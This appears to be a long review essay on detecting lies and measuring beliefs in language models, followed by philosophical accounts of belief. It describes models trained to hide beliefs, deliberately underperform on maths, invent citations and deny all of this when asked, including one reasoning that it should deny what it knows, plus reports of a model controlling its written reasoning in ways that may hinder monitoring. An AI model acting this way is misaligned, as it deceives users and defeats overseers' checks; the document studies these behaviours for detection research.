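Testing a lie detector requires a different kind of labeled example, in which a model says one thing and believes another. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that training a model to make false statements doesn't guarantee that the model disbelieves them. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn the response as a reflex. They examined seven existing families of such models and found little evidence for most of the supposed hidden beliefs. One model, which other researchers had trained to believe that its user was female, assumed that the user was male in 23% of the tests.

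Cooney and colleagues therefore trained their own models, giving each of seven hidden behaviours to two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They kept 13 of the resulting 14 models and dropped one that didn't lie consistently. Some believe the user is male, and some believe the user is female. Others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, invent academic citations or promote themselves. All 13 deny their hidden behaviour when asked. To create each model, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and replies to about 2,000 questions, had another model make small corrections, and trained the model on the results without the system prompt.

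When one of these models translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée", because it had written in its reasoning that the user was female. When the user asked directly about their gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer but should deny it, then replied that it had no information.

The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some models in unfamiliar situations where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. Of the models with a belief about gender, the older Qwen version used the belief in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The models that hide their mathematical ability reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

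### Four lie detectors

One of the four detectors is a judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the conversation, including the written reasoning, and rates how likely the reply is to be a lie. The Apollo probe is trained on the activations of models told to be honest or deceptive, and its scores are averaged over the reply. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no when someone asks the model whether it has just lied. The fourth detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after the reply, on the theory that lying affects them too.

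Cooney and colleagues first tested the detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They used a system prompt to tell each model to lie about trivia, and included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

Lies were much harder to detect in the trained models. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it correctly labels as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

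| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The researchers set it so that each detector would flag about 1% of ordinary replies. On the trained models, the Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold no longer separated them. Thresholds can also inflate a result. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an apparent error in the threshold code of an earlier study of this probe, the share of lies the probe caught fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.

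Training isn't the only reason for the drop either. The researchers gave untrained models the system prompts about the user's gender, and the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector also did poorly on them. Those two detectors seem to do poorly on this kind of lie whether it comes from training or a prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted versions, so its drop on the trained models is better evidence that training makes a lie harder to detect.

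### Why the reader of written reasoning had an advantage

The judge model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, far above the other detectors. But the judge reads the models' reasoning, and the researchers had removed responses whose reasoning did not show the hidden belief, which can inflate the judge's score. Suppose a model lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals the belief in 70 cases. A judge that relies entirely on such reasoning would catch 70 of the 100 lies. After the filter removes the other 30, it would catch all 70 that remain.

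This circularity also affects methods that don't use written reasoning. To show that a model is lying, researchers first have to establish what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. An answer key built this way contains only beliefs that some existing method can find. The tests in unfamiliar situations reduce the problem but don't remove it, since the researchers also counted beliefs that appeared only in the reasoning. Because they trained the models on reasoning that stated the belief, the models may have learned to write such sentences without being guided by them.

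A probe could therefore fail on these models because it missed a belief or because there was no belief to find. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that some of their lie labels may be wrong. They still think lie detectors could be useful alongside other checks, but that current ones are far from supporting, with 95% confidence, a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". Even on prompted lies, their best probe-type detector reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models.

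### Whether an implanted belief is a fair stand-in

A model forms its ordinary beliefs while learning about everything else. Researchers usually implant a belief afterwards, by training the finished assistant on thousands of documents about one topic. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, show that this can disturb unrelated beliefs. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing an AI with a hidden behaviour, then asked it whether various things were real or fictional. On average, the probability it gave to "real" rose from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company from *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter, although the documents had nothing to do with either.

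Truth probes showed a similar loss. The gap between real and made-up things shrank from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage points, but this time mostly because the probe's confidence that real things were real fell. If a model can no longer tell the two apart well, its acceptance of an implanted claim is weaker evidence that it believes the claim in the ordinary way.

The order of training seems to cause much of this damage. Nutter and colleagues trained a copy of the model from before it became an assistant, recorded how each weight changed, and added those changes to the finished assistant:

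new weights = assistant's weights + (early copy's weights after document training − before it)

They call this grafting. In a test with five false claims, the grafted model's belief score was 82 out of 100, compared with 93 for the usual method. It separated real from made-up things by 80.5 points, compared with 67.4 for the usual method and 87.3 for the original model. In another experiment, they trained an early copy of the model on the documents before turning it into an assistant. It accepted the invented things in the documents and became hardly more credulous about other invented things.

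Slocum and colleagues trained a finished assistant but put a tag before each invented document. Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag removes much of the damage but also makes the model show the implanted behaviour less. This problem may therefore affect the older results less than the Harry Potter figures suggest.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knows. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag. On new facts, 9% of responses met this standard before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, which raised the rate further. But a model can earn that reward by believing the fact or by learning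 to hide where it came from, and the score would be the same either way.

They therefore looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, a method that translates an activation into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. When the tag contained a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were common in the original model's activations. In the trained models, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts, even though the researchers had not trained against this measure. This is encouraging, but a model can show no signs of doubt and still not hold a belief. These models also gave up the facts more readily when a user pushed back than models trained on documents about a single fact did.

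### What Anthropic reports about its own models

AI developers could use such measurements to check a model before release. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says it experimented with three ways of looking inside the model: activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), attribution graphs (which trace how internal features contribute to an output), and sparse autoencoder features. These tools are broader than truth probes, and none of them scores a statement for truth by itself.

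Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both include the MASK honesty test and analyses of model internals. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that ask it to assert claims "it knows to be false", if it judges them fairly harmless. MASK infers what a model "knows" from its neutral answers, so a result of that kind is not an independent measure of the model's beliefs.

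The one detector that did well on Cooney and colleagues' trained models was a judge that reads a model's reasoning, and it can't find a belief that the model leaves out of that reasoning. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is among the models that Anthropic found most able to control what they write in their reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

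## Whether any of these readings is a belief

Suppose a model is trained on invented documents that say to bake cakes at 450°F. It then writes that temperature into code for a smart oven, and a truth probe classifies the claim as true. Someone could accept both results and still deny that the model believes anything about cakes. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and depending on the theory, the most important evidence is the oven code, the probe result or neither.

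### Four standards

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier tested early probes on negated statements, set out what a successful probe would have to find in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on a model. For example, an experimenter can pay a person who gives a claim the probability x 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. The person expects to earn the most when x is their real degree of belief. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would want any.

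Herrmann and Levinstein's first standard is accuracy, meaning that the representation should be mostly right about things the model ought to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text, since a developer could train a model on nothing but lies, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Probes on statements about cities easily meet the accuracy standard, though a probe that detected what most people believe would meet it too.

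Coherence requires the readings to be roughly consistent with one another, to stay the same when a statement is reworded, and to extend to combinations of statements. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict. The evidence for coherence is mixed. The general truth direction works on statements with "not", but probes do worse on statements with "or". Putting random letters before a statement also changed one probe's scores about half as much as adding a relevant premise did.

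Uniformity means that one way of reading beliefs works across subjects. If a direction stood for "true" in statements about cities and "false" in statements about numbers, researchers would need two ways. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity, because affirmative and negated city statements had different truth directions. Bürger and colleagues' formula handles that case, but probes trained on five kinds of truth barely beat chance on two kinds of lie. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard. It is meant to let researchers read beliefs on questions for which they have no labels, and a model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense.

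The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation when producing text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should start recommending the newspaper.

Use has the least support of the four. Most successful steering experiments changed only whether a model labelled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", a narrow task that a direction learned from likely and unlikely text could also do. When Ying and colleagues steered with a general truth direction, wrong answers became more likely relative to right ones. Models did use implanted facts in practical tasks, but Slocum and colleagues measured that behaviour and the probe's output separately, so their results don't show that the state the probe detected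 produced the behaviour. A stronger test would be to push the cake claim towards "false" along the probe's direction and check whether the oven code went back to 350°F.

Use is also hard to test because beliefs affect behaviour only together with goals. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, more true beliefs would make an honest model better at informing people and a deceptive one better at misleading them. Without knowing the model's goals, researchers can't predict what changing a belief should do. They can make a clear prediction in a grammar experiment, where changing a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word.

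All four standards come in degrees, and there is no set threshold for counting as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very useful to say that a model has beliefs if none of its representations came close to meeting the standards.

### A state with the right content and role

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Their best example is a small language model trained on lists of moves in Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes of its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, as Goldstein and Levinstein recount in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* When researchers changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the model's moves fit the altered board.

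In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sorts theories of mental content by whether they rely on information (what a state correlates with) or use (what the state goes on to cause). Many philosophers now think that a good theory needs both. The Othello experiments provide evidence of both, so they show what a complete case would look like. The rules of the game determine which moves are legal on the altered board, so researchers can check whether changing the model's internal state has the right effect on its moves. Truth probes provide plenty of evidence about what a state correlates with, but much less about what it causes.

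Goldstein and Levinstein go through several leading theories of representation and conclude that language models represent the world. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether these representations guide action steadily enough to be beliefs. They expect the question to become easier for representationalists, since researchers can inspect every number in a model and can't do anything similar with a brain.

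Even a state with the right content might not be a belief, because people also hope, fear and suppose things. Someone working out whether a match will go ahead may suppose that it is raining without believing it. Chalmers therefore asks researchers to identify the attitude as well as the content. Truth probes mostly don't do this, and Schouten and colleagues' probes behaved much as a detector of suppositions would.

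Chalmers also separates standing beliefs from judgements that are active at a given moment. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a language model, the standing belief would have to be in the weights and the judgement in the activations. A truth probe reads the activations that a statement has just produced, so it can detect at most a judgement. To infer a standing belief, researchers need to see the same judgement arise from many different prompts.

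A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a standing belief in them couldn't change, however strong the evidence against it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs must respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to what they read within a conversation. They allow that this might leave models with changing judgements but no standing beliefs.

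### What best explains the behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if that hypothesis explains its behaviour well, and they don't require any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, illustrate this with a person buying coffee and an apple falling from a tree. If we suppose that the person wants coffee, we can easily make fairly accurate predictions in many situations, such as that the person won't want more after several cups. Supposing that the apple wants to reach the ground predicts nothing unless we can tell independently when it wants to.

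Ancient people knew almost nothing about the brain, yet they were right that their neighbours had beliefs. Interpretationism explains how they could be right, and why creatures with completely different internal workings could have beliefs.

The theory has considerable strengths when applied to language models. If a user mentions that Lu is a professor of French history, a model will describe Lu as someone who teaches, does research and reads French. In principle, one could predict this from the model's weights, but no person could do the calculation. We can make most of the same predictions immediately by assuming that the model believes what it has read about Lu.

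This view allows some inconsistency. If the model invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, the belief hypothesis still predicts that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald say that the hypothesis would stop explaining the model's other answers about Lu if they conflicted badly, and that the model would have no beliefs at all if this happened on every subject. The small models whose answers about vipers hardly respected implications would do poorly by this measure. Capable models did much better in Smolin and Wilder's results, where a single degree of belief inferred from some answers predicted the others. For an interpretationist, that is much more than indirect evidence, because having a belief consists in this kind of predictive success across enough situations.

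Stable answers might still not be enough, because most interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. Believing that the shop is open partly means being disposed to go there if one wants milk. A model that reliably answered "true" but pursued nothing would lack the desires this account requires. Goldstein and Levinstein see better evidence in coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test the code, and change the plan when it fails. But users set these agents' goals, and the tendencies the agents acquire in training shift with the prompt.

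Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One reply is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. That would fit the conversation about chakras, in which both the answers and the probe's scores reversed. But if so, a developer who checked what a model believed before release would have checked a different agent from the ones users talk to.

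Another reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people without believing all of them. If so, the internal readings should stay the same while the answers change. They stayed nearly the same when a system prompt told Llama to play a historical figure, but they changed in the chakra conversation.

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* also treats belief mainly as a matter of what a system is disposed to do, but compares beliefs to personality traits. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to avoid buying them, to think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them, and so on, robustly across many situations. No single disposition is essential. Someone who believes they are hideous may still praise a friend's new pair out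 of tact, or wear them to put off a suitor.

On this account, a probe can provide evidence of a belief but can't settle whether there is one, because a model that had the internal state but lacked the dispositions wouldn't have the belief. When only some of the dispositions are present, Schwitzgebel calls it an in-between case. The model that applied the inverse cube law of gravity in some tasks and rejected it in another fits that description. The question of whether it believes the law would then have no yes-or-no answer, like the question of whether someone who is lively with friends and silent at parties is an extravert.

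Schwitzgebel thinks that when people ascribe beliefs, they also care about conscious experience, such as the feeling of surprise when a belief turns out to be false. On this view, a system without any experience could be an in-between believer at best. For AI systems, Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*", which covers behavioural dispositions and cognitive dispositions that can be defined through behaviour, without implying consciousness.

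### Whether "belief" is the wrong word

Deflationists think this vocabulary misdescribes a program for continuing text. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that the better models become at mimicking human language, the more people see them as humanlike, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" make this worse. In a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, Shanahan says that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

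Calling a state a "belief" leads people to expect that it persists between conversations, guides action and changes only for a reason. Measurements on models often don't meet these expectations. In Tran's experiments, for example, a probe's score rose when the user just repeated the question. A deflationist can say that the probe has found a feature useful for predicting text, and that calling this feature a belief only creates false expectations.

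Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument infers how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth in many matters because doing so helped them leave descendants. Training to predict text could likewise lead a model to track the truth, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, answer two broader arguments. The first is that if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a detail, perhaps it never had the ability. They reply that people also fail in odd ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", although the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude that they can't understand questions. A failure counts against an ability only if lacking the ability is the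 best explanation for the failure.

The other argument is that beliefs are superfluous because prediction, or matrix multiplication, already explains everything a model writes. But a full account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that the person has no beliefs, so the two kinds of explanation can both be true. And "it predicts the next token" would be true of a model whether it solved every puzzle or none.

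These replies work best against the most general form of deflationism. A specific alternative can explain the evidence better than the belief hypothesis does. For example, the familiarity explanation correctly predicts that some probes will reverse on negated statements. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves say that such predictions come from the particular hypothesis of shallow pattern matching, not from the fact that models predict text. Deflationists can therefore make a stronger case by finding confounds than by describing how training works.

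They think it can be legitimate to ascribe mental states that require little, such as beliefs and desires, to models, while staying cautious about consciousness. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's undemanding account, a belief is an internal state with a content and the typical causal role of beliefs. They would call such a state in a model an "F-belief" and count it as a real mental state, though it may be leaner than a human belief. A deflationist could object that this just relabels a computer's internal state. Their reply is that Fodor's conditions pick out a real kind of state and are not an arbitrary definition. This argument only removes obstacles to ascribing beliefs to models, and experiments on use are still needed to determine whether any model meets the conditions.

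Chalmers offers a way to continue the work without settling the dispute. In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems that people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but stipulates this as the meaning of a new word rather than claiming that this is what belief is. That leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

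That lets researchers discuss what a model quasi-believes about cakes without first agreeing on a theory of mind, but it doesn't make measurement easier. They still have to find out which hypothesis best explains the model's behaviour, and the new term doesn't explain why a model gives one answer in tests and another in use. Chalmers also ties the quasi-agent to a thread of conversation rather than to the model as a whole, so a quasi-belief found in one thread may not exist in the next.

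### Belief or acceptance

A defence lawyer may treat a client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing it. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on for some purpose. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it.

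Claims that a model accepts can affect what it writes, cover many subjects and fit together reasonably well, so they could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief. On plain facts they would usually be accurate too. But unlike beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, acceptance varies with the practical stakes. A probe trained on true and false statements about cities is given no examples in which a model accepts a claim without believing it, or believes a claim without accepting it.

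Some philosophers think that beliefs themselves vary with context. Someone may tell a colleague that the post office closes at five and an hour later plan to drop off a parcel there at six. On this view, the person's beliefs are split into fragments, and different situations bring up different fragments. A probe used in a single setting would detect only one fragment.

Friedman and Duede conclude that research should start with behaviour across many situations. They suggest varying a model's instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use and the length of the preceding conversation. In one study they describe, researchers asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models' stated views shifted after a debate or after reading about the subject, and their choices changed accordingly.

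They support the proposal with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and researchers had studied this sense by applying signals to the whole fish. By watching the fish hunt, the researchers learned that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments. Studying truth in language models only through isolated sentences about cities would be an equivalent mistake.

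A model can act differently when the stakes change, though, even if its belief stays the same. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.2, and a tent costs $100. At a picnic where rain would do $300 of damage, the expected loss is 0.2 × 300 = $60, so the tent isn't worth buying. At a wedding where rain would do $5,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1,000, so the tent is worth buying. Acceptance becomes the better explanation only if no single probability fits the model's choices, which Smolin and Wilder's method can check.

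The best answer to Friedman and Duede is that behaviour alone can't separate belief from performance. A model that believes a claim and a model that has learned to act as if it did may behave identically in every situation that testers think of. They could still differ in a situation that nobody tested, which is the one that matters if the worry is deception. Cooney and colleagues' models all denied their hidden behaviour when asked, and it showed mainly in their written reasoning. Friedman and Duede concede that stated beliefs need not be real ones and that behaviour may not match belief. They also note that a model may change its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it.

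In situations like the ones already tested, it is reasonable to say that people who deploy models mostly need to know what a model will do and can leave its beliefs aside. In new situations, the reason for the behaviour matters, because a model that was only acting as if it believed a statement may stop doing so.

Researchers can also apply the same probe to the same claim in a role-play, an argument and a plain question. The truth probe reacted only weakly to the Darwin role, which is consistent with the model accepting the role without believing its claims. But prompts that argued for a false fact often changed a probe's output, so we can't assume that a probe will distinguish acceptance from belief. Friedman and Duede's own proposal includes looking inside models. Behavioural tests can identify situations in which belief, acceptance and performance should differ, and researchers can then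 use probes and steering to check whether the same internal state is involved in each.

### Which claim the sentence makes

All of these theories are about believing a claim, and the experiments almost always specify that claim with a sentence. But the same sentence can make different claims in different contexts, as "It is hot outside" does in Cairo in July and in Oslo in January. A philosopher who records a person's beliefs therefore has to record the claim that a sentence expresses in a given context, as David Lewis did in a format that Chalmers proposes to adapt for AI systems.

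Some philosophers doubt that a model's sentences make any claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have these. If that is right, a model that answers "true" hasn't asserted anything. Lederman and Mahowald describe a difficulty for such views. They asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe the person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Reign of Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no earlier text had used it for him. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to him.

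The dispute over whether a model's words mean anything affects output-based tests more than probes. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. The sentences may mean nothing when that person says them, but the person still has beliefs. In a probe experiment, people write the statements, so the statements mean something, but the model's internal state may not be about the same thing.

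For a sentence with several meanings, there may be no single thing that it is about. Suppose a model gives "A tomato is a vegetable" a probability of 0.97 in the cooking sense and 0.02 in the botanical sense. It is nearly certain about both. If its activations reflect a blend of the two senses, and a perfect probe reads that blend, the score depends on q, the weight of the cooking sense:

score = 0.97q + 0.02(1 − q)

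The score of 0.495 at q = 0.5 looks like ignorance, and the score of 0.78 at q = 0.8 looks like a moderately confident belief, but neither score describes the model's view of either claim.

The standard of coherence doesn't reliably reveal the problem. If the weights stay at 0.5 for "A tomato is not a vegetable", the negated sentence scores 0.505. The two scores add up to 1, as coherence requires, so the blend passes. But adding "not" could also change the weights, because people who say that a tomato is not a vegetable usually have botany in mind. Suppose the cooking sense has a weight of 0.8 in the original sentence and 0.2 in the negated one. The original still scores 0.78, and the negated one scores 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.79. The model now seems to believe both a sentence and its negation, although its scores within each sense are consistent.

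An apparent contradiction between a statement and its negation can therefore come from an ambiguous sentence rather than from the model or the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein note that most work on measuring belief has used sentences, and suggest studying how models represent the possibilities themselves. Until someone finds a way to do that, researchers can write out each meaning as a separate statement. The new statements will also contain ambiguous words, but the ambiguity stops mattering once all the remaining meanings get the same verdict.

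The question "Does the model believe this sentence?" has a single answer only if the sentence makes one specific claim. Marks and Tegmark's city statements do this almost by design. "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" does not, because it leaves open how large the increase is, where it happens and over how many years. A model could have a firm view on every version of the claim and still have no single view on the sentence.
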